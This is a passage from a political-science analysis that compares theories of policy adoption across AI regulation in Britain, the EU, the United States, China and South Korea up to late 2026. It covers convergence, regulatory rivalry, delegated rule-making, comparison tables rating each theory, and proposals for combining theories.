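Crum's August 2025 assessment was a forecast. His point about divisibility is stronger for applications than for the models underneath them, because a developer can switch off a feature in one country, but training a separate model for Europe would be extremely expensive. As a rough measure of how divisible the market is, the delay study found that companies released about nine in ten models in the EU and the United States at the same time. They seldom separated the two markets, but they could when they wanted to.

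The training thresholds offer a small test of the two theories. South Korea and California both legislated after the EU but adopted the figure from Biden's order, not the EU's lower one. South Korea's duties for "high-impact" uses, however, resemble the EU's duties for "high-risk" uses. Experimentalist governance predicts this kind of selective copying, although similar wording does not prove that anyone copied.

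When jurisdictions adopt similar rules, a common source is often more likely than one jurisdiction influencing another. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills, the EU Act and companies' own safety policies, finds an imperfect consensus that governments and companies produced together. For example, SB 53 and the EU's Code both require a written safety framework, but leading developers had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one.

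This mostly helps the process theories. The multiple streams framework needs an account of where solutions come from, and Kingdon assumed that they were domestic. The *de facto* effect could even explain the absence of a law. If developers follow the EU's rules worldwide, British ministers get some of the benefit without legislating, so they have less reason to legislate. This is a conjecture, and it is hard to reconcile with the ministers' stated fear that such rules drive developers away.

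### Similar strategies, different laws

Researchers on policy convergence study whether governments' policies become more alike over time, so similarity on a single date is not enough to show it. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 states and territories and found 95 published AI strategies. They analysed the goals, means and principles in 74 of these and in three regional strategies.

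Governments agreed most on goals that almost no one opposes. Support for AI research appeared in 71 of the 74 national strategies, and ethical use of AI in 68. Governments differed much more over human rights goals, public participation, and principles such as diversity and inclusion. Faveri and Bhasin borrow the phrase "divergence within convergence" to describe how governments adopt the same general language and then do different things.

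The study covers strategies rather than binding rules, so it cannot explain why the EU fines developers and Britain does not. It does show that official statements can be misleading evidence, because two governments may both promise safe and ethical AI when only one intends to enforce it.

Convergence research also shows that the process theories all assume each country is a separate test. If governments copy each other, two countries with the same rule may amount to one piece of evidence, a difficulty anthropologists call Galton's problem. The timing helps to limit it here, because EU member states had drafted rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared, and the Chinese departments were extending their own earlier rules when they wrote theirs. The computation thresholds were set much less independently.

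### Racing to regulate, then racing not to

Governments also react to each other as rivals. About a year after ChatGPT's release, Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Global Competition for AI Regulation, or a Framework for AI Diplomacy?* described a contest among the United States, the EU and China to write the rules first. By 2026, Taeihagh was describing the opposite to NUS, a "race to the bottom" in which the United States and China hesitate to regulate their own companies for fear of falling behind. According to *Public-Private Powerplays in Generative AI Era* (2024), the US government wants to restrain its technology companies but needs them to compete with China.

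The main weakness of rivalry as a theory is that it explains both more regulation and less, so something else must determine the direction. The Carnegie Endowment proposes one such factor for China, where it argues that leaders tighten control when they feel strong. Rivalry is also hard to separate from company power, because companies use it as an argument. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, include the national interest among the narratives used to justify giving industry what it wants.

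Direct pressure is easier to trace. Crum reports that the Trump administration's objections to EU digital rules, together with complaints from European companies and politicians, led the Commission to consider pausing the AI Act. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus a few months later, so the timing fits, but European demands explain the content of the amending law better than American ones. American developers had most to gain from weaker duties on general-purpose models, which the law barely changed. It mainly helped firms with high-risk systems and makers of machinery.

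The fight over the proposed ban on American state AI laws is a similar case. Ted Cruz and other supporters argued that the United States could not beat China with fifty sets of AI rules, but domestic objections outweighed that argument in the Senate.

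## Where do the theories break down when the cases are compared?

Company power and foreign pressure help explain what ministers and legislators wanted, and domestic institutions affect whether they could get it. A researcher can find out how much the institutions explain either by comparing governments with each other or by comparing one government with itself at an earlier date.

### Comparing governments with each other

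The philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the logic of such comparisons in *A System of Logic* (1843). If two cases are alike in every respect but one and turn out differently, that difference is probably the cause. Mill doubted that the method would work for politics, because no two countries are that similar. A weaker version can still rule out explanations. If two governments share a set of features and only one has binding rules, those features alone cannot explain the rules.

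The table applies this to the four main systems and South Korea, and reduces each feature to a yes or a no.

| Government | Disciplined parties | Legislature delegates rule-making | Executive dominates law-making | Binding rules for model developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| US, federal | No | Yes | No | No |
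| South Korea | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Britain and China match on these three features, as do the EU and the federal United States, yet only one government in each pair has binding rules. So no combination of the three features can predict which governments regulate.

The table may be too crude, since it omits two differences that probably matter. A Chinese department can bind companies without a vote in the legislature. A Commission proposal starts a procedure that Parliament and the Council usually complete, while Congress can ignore a president's proposals. But a researcher who adds a feature after seeing the outcomes can always find one that fits. For example, population fits the four main systems perfectly, because the two with more than 400 million inhabitants have binding rules and the other two do not. South Korea breaks the pattern, since it has binding rules and only about 52 million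 people.

The small number of cases causes this problem. Three yes-or-no features can combine in eight ways, but the five governments cover only three of those combinations. Chun and colleagues attribute the differences between the EU, China and the United States to culture, politics and the economy, but these places differ on all three, so the comparison cannot show which one matters. Official goals can hardly explain why the rules differ, because CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) finds broadly the same main policy objectives in the United States, China, the EU and the "middle powers".

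The cases also influence each other in ways other than copying. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 lay behind both the British clause and the Commission's inquiry, so the two responses are not independent evidence that accidents lead to government action. Elections abroad can matter too. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement after the Democrats won Congress.

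In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) give reasons to expect such links: AI's harms cross borders, and multinational companies do much of its development. They cite a Council of Europe inventory in which international organisations launched 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, and national authorities 154. A comparison of national governments therefore misses about half of these initiatives.

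Finally, governments can reach the same outcome by different routes (equifinality). Neither Britain nor the United States had a national law on frontier models in December 2026. Members of Congress introduced dozens of AI bills but could not agree on a general one, while British ministers could have passed a bill but never introduced one. A single shared cause therefore probably does not explain both outcomes.

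### Comparing a government with itself

A researcher who compares the same government at different times can keep most of its institutions constant. Whatever stayed the same cannot by itself explain why the policy changed.

| System | Change of course | What stayed the same | What changed in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2024–2026 | Ministers promised an AI bill, dropped it, then added an AI clause to a cyber bill | Labour's majority, the whips, the powers of the Lords | Growth became the priority; later came a new prime minister and the summer's AI incidents |
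| EU, 2023–2026 | Lawmakers agreed the AI Act, then postponed its high-risk rules | How Parliament and the Council vote | Elections in the EU and Germany; standards were late |
| US, 2023–2025 | One president imposed a reporting duty and the next revoked it | The president's power to issue and revoke orders | The president |
| China, April–July 2023 | The regulator published strict draft rules, then milder final ones | The regulator's legal powers | Scholars and companies objected; six more departments signed |

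In all four cases the institutions hardly changed, but the people, events or available information did. The institutions still mattered because they determined how much difference a change could make. Trump ended the reporting duty with one signature after he replaced Biden, whereas Burnham's ministers at first still refused to regulate developers after he replaced Starmer. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım similarly treat institutions as "intervening variables", which influence who wins a conflict over interests and ideas but do not produce outcomes on their own.

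This test also has a weakness, because several things often change at once. The order of events can sometimes separate them, as it does for Burnham's arrival and the AI incidents, but there is no such evidence for China's draft.

An institution's effect can also change while its form stays the same. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım mention that bargaining between the state, unions and employers limited the options for reform in post-war Germany, until policymakers found ways around it in the early 2000s. But a defender of institutional explanations who makes this argument needs evidence, other than the new policy itself, that the institution had weakened.

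### Party discipline

Party discipline predicts what happens to a proposal much better than it predicts whether anyone will make one. British ministers repeatedly used their Commons majority to remove the Lords' copyright rule. Republicans held 53 seats in the US Senate, but their leaders could not save the ban on state AI laws. But the British majority was just as large when ministers dropped their AI bill. Discipline can also prevent new rules, since it lets a government defeat those that others propose.

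A deal between institutions can sometimes have the same effect as party discipline. The EU has no government majority to whip, but the European Parliament voted on the AI Omnibus in June 2026 as if it had one, after its negotiators had agreed the text with member state governments. According to a note from the Council of the EU, Parliament adopted the compromise and no other amendment. Eleven amendments would have come to a vote only if a procedural motion had passed.

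Whether a suitable bill is already moving seems to matter more for getting AI in front of a legislature. EU negotiators added general-purpose models to a bill on AI uses, British ministers and Chinese legislators added AI to cyber security legislation, and US Republicans put their ban on state AI laws in a budget bill. Tallberg and colleagues distinguish three ways new rules appear: lawyers reinterpret existing rules, lawmakers add to them, or lawmakers write a new framework. They were writing about international law, where, for example, states added provisions on automated driving in 2015 to a 1968 road traffic convention, but the distinction also applies to national law.

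Party discipline helps determine who can add AI provisions to other bills. In Britain, an AI clause became a realistic prospect only when ministers decided to table one, whereas in the United States Ted Cruz and his allies could attach their ban to a bill without being sure of their own party's votes. California and South Korea are exceptions because both passed separate AI laws.

### Delegated rule-making

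Most of the theories study the legislative stage, but delegation moves much of the content of AI rules to later stages. In the EU, the AI Act led to the Code of Practice, which led to European Commission guidance on the Code's eighth commitment. Parliament and the Council voted only on the Act. In the guidance, the Commission interprets the Code as lawyers interpret statutes, by looking at the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose.

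In the United States, Biden's reporting duty relied on power that Congress had delegated in the Defense Production Act 73 years earlier, before there was any AI to regulate. A study of how that law was adopted could explain the president's power but not the threshold of 10^26 operations. In China, government departments themselves issued the chatbot rules, and a technical standards body then decided how many forbidden questions a model must refuse.

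Delegation also lets the Commission set an agenda after a law has passed. LexisNexis notes that where an EU law is silent on timing, the Commission may decide when to adopt the measures that complete it. The Commission can therefore leave a subject alone for years without a vote on the delay. Bertuzzi describes the AI Act's unchanged computation threshold as an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market without becoming unpredictable.

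Because only some decisions have been delegated, theories of adoption can still explain who has to comply and who enforces the rules, but they often miss how demanding the rules are in practice.

### Executive dominance

Executive control of rule-making shortens the time between a decision and a rule, but does not make the decision come sooner. China issued its final chatbot rules about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, and Biden issued his order after 11 months. The AI Act took 20 months from the same date to enter into force, although the EU had started work on it earlier. But British ministers, who dominate Parliament, had adopted no binding rules for developers after four years, and China had published no draft of its comprehensive AI law 42 months after the State Council announced it.

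It also does not explain why rules become softer. Rules softened in China, the EU and California, but the executive controlled the whole process only in China.

The evidence on reversal better supports the idea that executive dominance matters, since Trump needed nobody's consent to revoke Biden's order. However, the ability to act quickly does not make an order legally strong. According to *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, it is uncertain whether Trump's own order against state AI laws will hold up constitutionally.

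British and Chinese leaders could also have reversed earlier policies easily, but they mostly extended them. The EU postponed central parts of the AI Act within two years, even though Parliament and the Council both had to agree. An executive that faces few constraints can easily reverse a policy, but will do so only if its leader wants to.

### How the theories score

The next table rates how well each of the four theories explains when rules appear, what the rules contain, why some governments do not act, and why governments reverse course. "Good" means the theory fits the evidence in most of the four main systems, "partial" means it fits in some, and "weak" means it is wrong or offers no explanation in most.

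| Theory | Timing | Content | Inaction | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple streams framework | Good: the Chinese rules, Biden's order and the British clause followed datable events, though EU drafts came before ChatGPT | Partial: it traces ideas that were ready beforehand but misses what officials wrote later | Partial: it identifies what was missing, but in Britain in 2024 that was mainly the leaders' will | Partial: a new president opened a window, but a new British government changed little |
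| Advocacy coalition framework | Weak: it allows for shocks, but it explains change over a decade or more | Partial: stable beliefs fit the European Parliament, but France changed sides under the same government | Partial: much the same specialists advised both British governments | Partial: a new governing party reversed US policy, but did not transform British policy |
| Punctuated equilibrium theory | Weak: it predicts how often large changes happen, not when | Weak: it fits Britain's small steps and the EU's large law but does not explain their terms | Partial: it explains neglect, but British ministers discussed AI constantly | Partial: EU changes to the rules on models were small, but the delay for high-risk uses was not |
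| Veto player theory | Weak: it shows whether change is possible, not when it will come | Partial: the EU deal fell between recorded positions, but Chinese ministries' positions are secret | Partial: it fits Congress, but Britain's only veto player could have acted | Good: one person could revoke an order, while amending the AI Act took two institutions |

Another author could reasonably move several of these scores by one step. The columns also favour some theories, because a theory can score badly on a question it was never meant to answer. Kingdon, for example, wrote mainly about agenda-setting. Howlett, McConnell and Perl (2016), in *Moving Policy Theory Forward*, criticise the advocacy coalition framework for treating the decision as a black box, without explaining how coalitions' demands become policy.

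None of the theories scores "good" on content or inaction. Much of the content comes from delegated rules, and inaction often happens before there is a bill to study. Both gaps might be fixable.

### Windows after a law has passed

One repair is to treat each important delegated decision as a separate case with its own policy window. Laws often contain a timetable, so a researcher can list the windows in advance. This would address the old objection that a researcher can always find a window afterwards. The theory would then predict that officials act on subjects with a legal deadline and neglect those without one unless something else draws attention to them.

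The EU evidence so far mostly fits the idea that deadlines prompt action. The Code of Practice had a deadline and came out about two months late. The Commission adopted its enforcement procedure 13 days before it needed it. The computation threshold has no review date, and the Commission has not changed it. But the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, so a deadline alone is not enough. The delegated acts on medical devices, due by August 2027, will test this further.

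Howlett and colleagues propose a larger change to the theory, extending Kingdon's framework from three streams to five. They argue that three streams cannot describe the later stages, when programme administrators and policy analysts become central. The five-stream version is more realistic, but each added stream gives researchers another place to look for an explanation. The list of deadlines is a smaller change and easier to test.

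Howlett and colleagues also warn that, once a government has chosen a policy, people may join a coalition for the resources it offers rather than because they share its beliefs. A company's signature on the Code is therefore poor evidence that it believes in the AI Act. Coalition researchers would do better to compare what companies said before the law passed with what they say now.

### Laws that nobody introduces

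A second repair would be a theory of why some promised laws never reach a legislature. Governments leave a public record of their promises, so researchers could start there. Labour's manifesto and the State Council's 2023 plan, for example, both promised AI legislation. A study could list all such promises by one government and compare those that became bills with those that did not, much as Crenson compared his two steel towns.

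One hypothesis for such a study is that when a legislature offers little resistance, the resistance may move to an earlier stage. Departments that know a bill will pass have more reason to fight over it before it appears. In both Britain and China, the comprehensive law stalled inside the executive, before legislators saw a text. In the United States, where any member of Congress can introduce a bill, the failures happened in public. The British and Chinese cases are only enough to suggest this hypothesis, and evidence of what ministries argue about in private is scarce, though Breese reported in October that the British government was struggling to agree how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address.

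Existing voluntary arrangements may also make a law less likely. Constantin cites a Guardian report that British officials fear the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created. That access depends on companies' cooperation, so a measure that ministers once presented as a step towards regulation now gives officials a reason to avoid it. Kingdon noticed something similar in American transport policy, where existing programmes had strengthened the highway lobby, which then defended them against new ones.

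### Can the theories work together?

The third repair is to combine the theories. Cairney (2013), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, describes three ways to use several theories. Researchers can merge them into a single theory, use them side by side to get different insights, or test them against each other and choose the best one.

Researchers can merge theories, use several together or test them against each other, but each approach has problems. Merging is hard because theories from different traditions may use the same word for different things. An election is a "window" in one theory and a "shock" in another, but a window lasts for months while the effects of a shock may take years. Using several theories properly takes more time and money than most researchers have. Testing theories against each other requires agreed rules for choosing the best one, and Cairney argues that the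 story a researcher tells about a case influences which theory seems best. An account of the AI Act that starts with the release of ChatGPT makes policy windows look important, while one that starts with the December 2023 negotiations makes veto players look important.

Howlett and colleagues object to "duelling" frameworks and want to fit the multiple streams and advocacy coalition frameworks into the older idea of a policy cycle, which divides policymaking into agenda-setting, formulation, decision, implementation and evaluation. Sabatier had criticised the cycle for not explaining what moves a policy from one stage to the next, and the newer theories could provide that explanation. The difficulty is that the stages overlap. The EU amended the AI Act before most of its high-risk rules applied, so it was making new decisions while still implementing the old ones.

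The main objection to combining theories is that the result becomes too flexible to test. Suppose that four theories have no explanatory value, and each has an even chance of fitting any outcome, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fits is 1 − (1/2)^4, or about 94%. A researcher who can choose the theory after seeing the outcome will therefore nearly always find one that seems to work.

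Cairney replies that insisting on one rigid scientific standard may do more harm than good, because it discourages collaboration between researchers who work in different ways. He is right that a strict contest would not be neutral, but the arithmetic problem remains whether or not researchers collaborate.

A better answer is to decide beforehand what each theory has to explain. If each of the four worthless theories had to answer one question assigned in advance, the chance that all four would be right by luck would be (1/2)^4, or about 6%. The scores suggest a way to divide the questions. The multiple streams framework would have to explain when an issue is taken up. Veto player theory would have to explain which changes can pass and which are easy to undo, and delegation theory would cover what officials do with the powers they receive.

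A combined account of this kind would be in doubt if governments often adopted new AI rules with no preceding accident, election or other datable change, or if the EU passed a law that the more reluctant institution liked less than the existing rules. The four systems cannot count as evidence for the account, because the division was based on them. It would have to explain decisions that were not used to develop it, such as the next round of EU delegated acts or the first AI laws in other countries.
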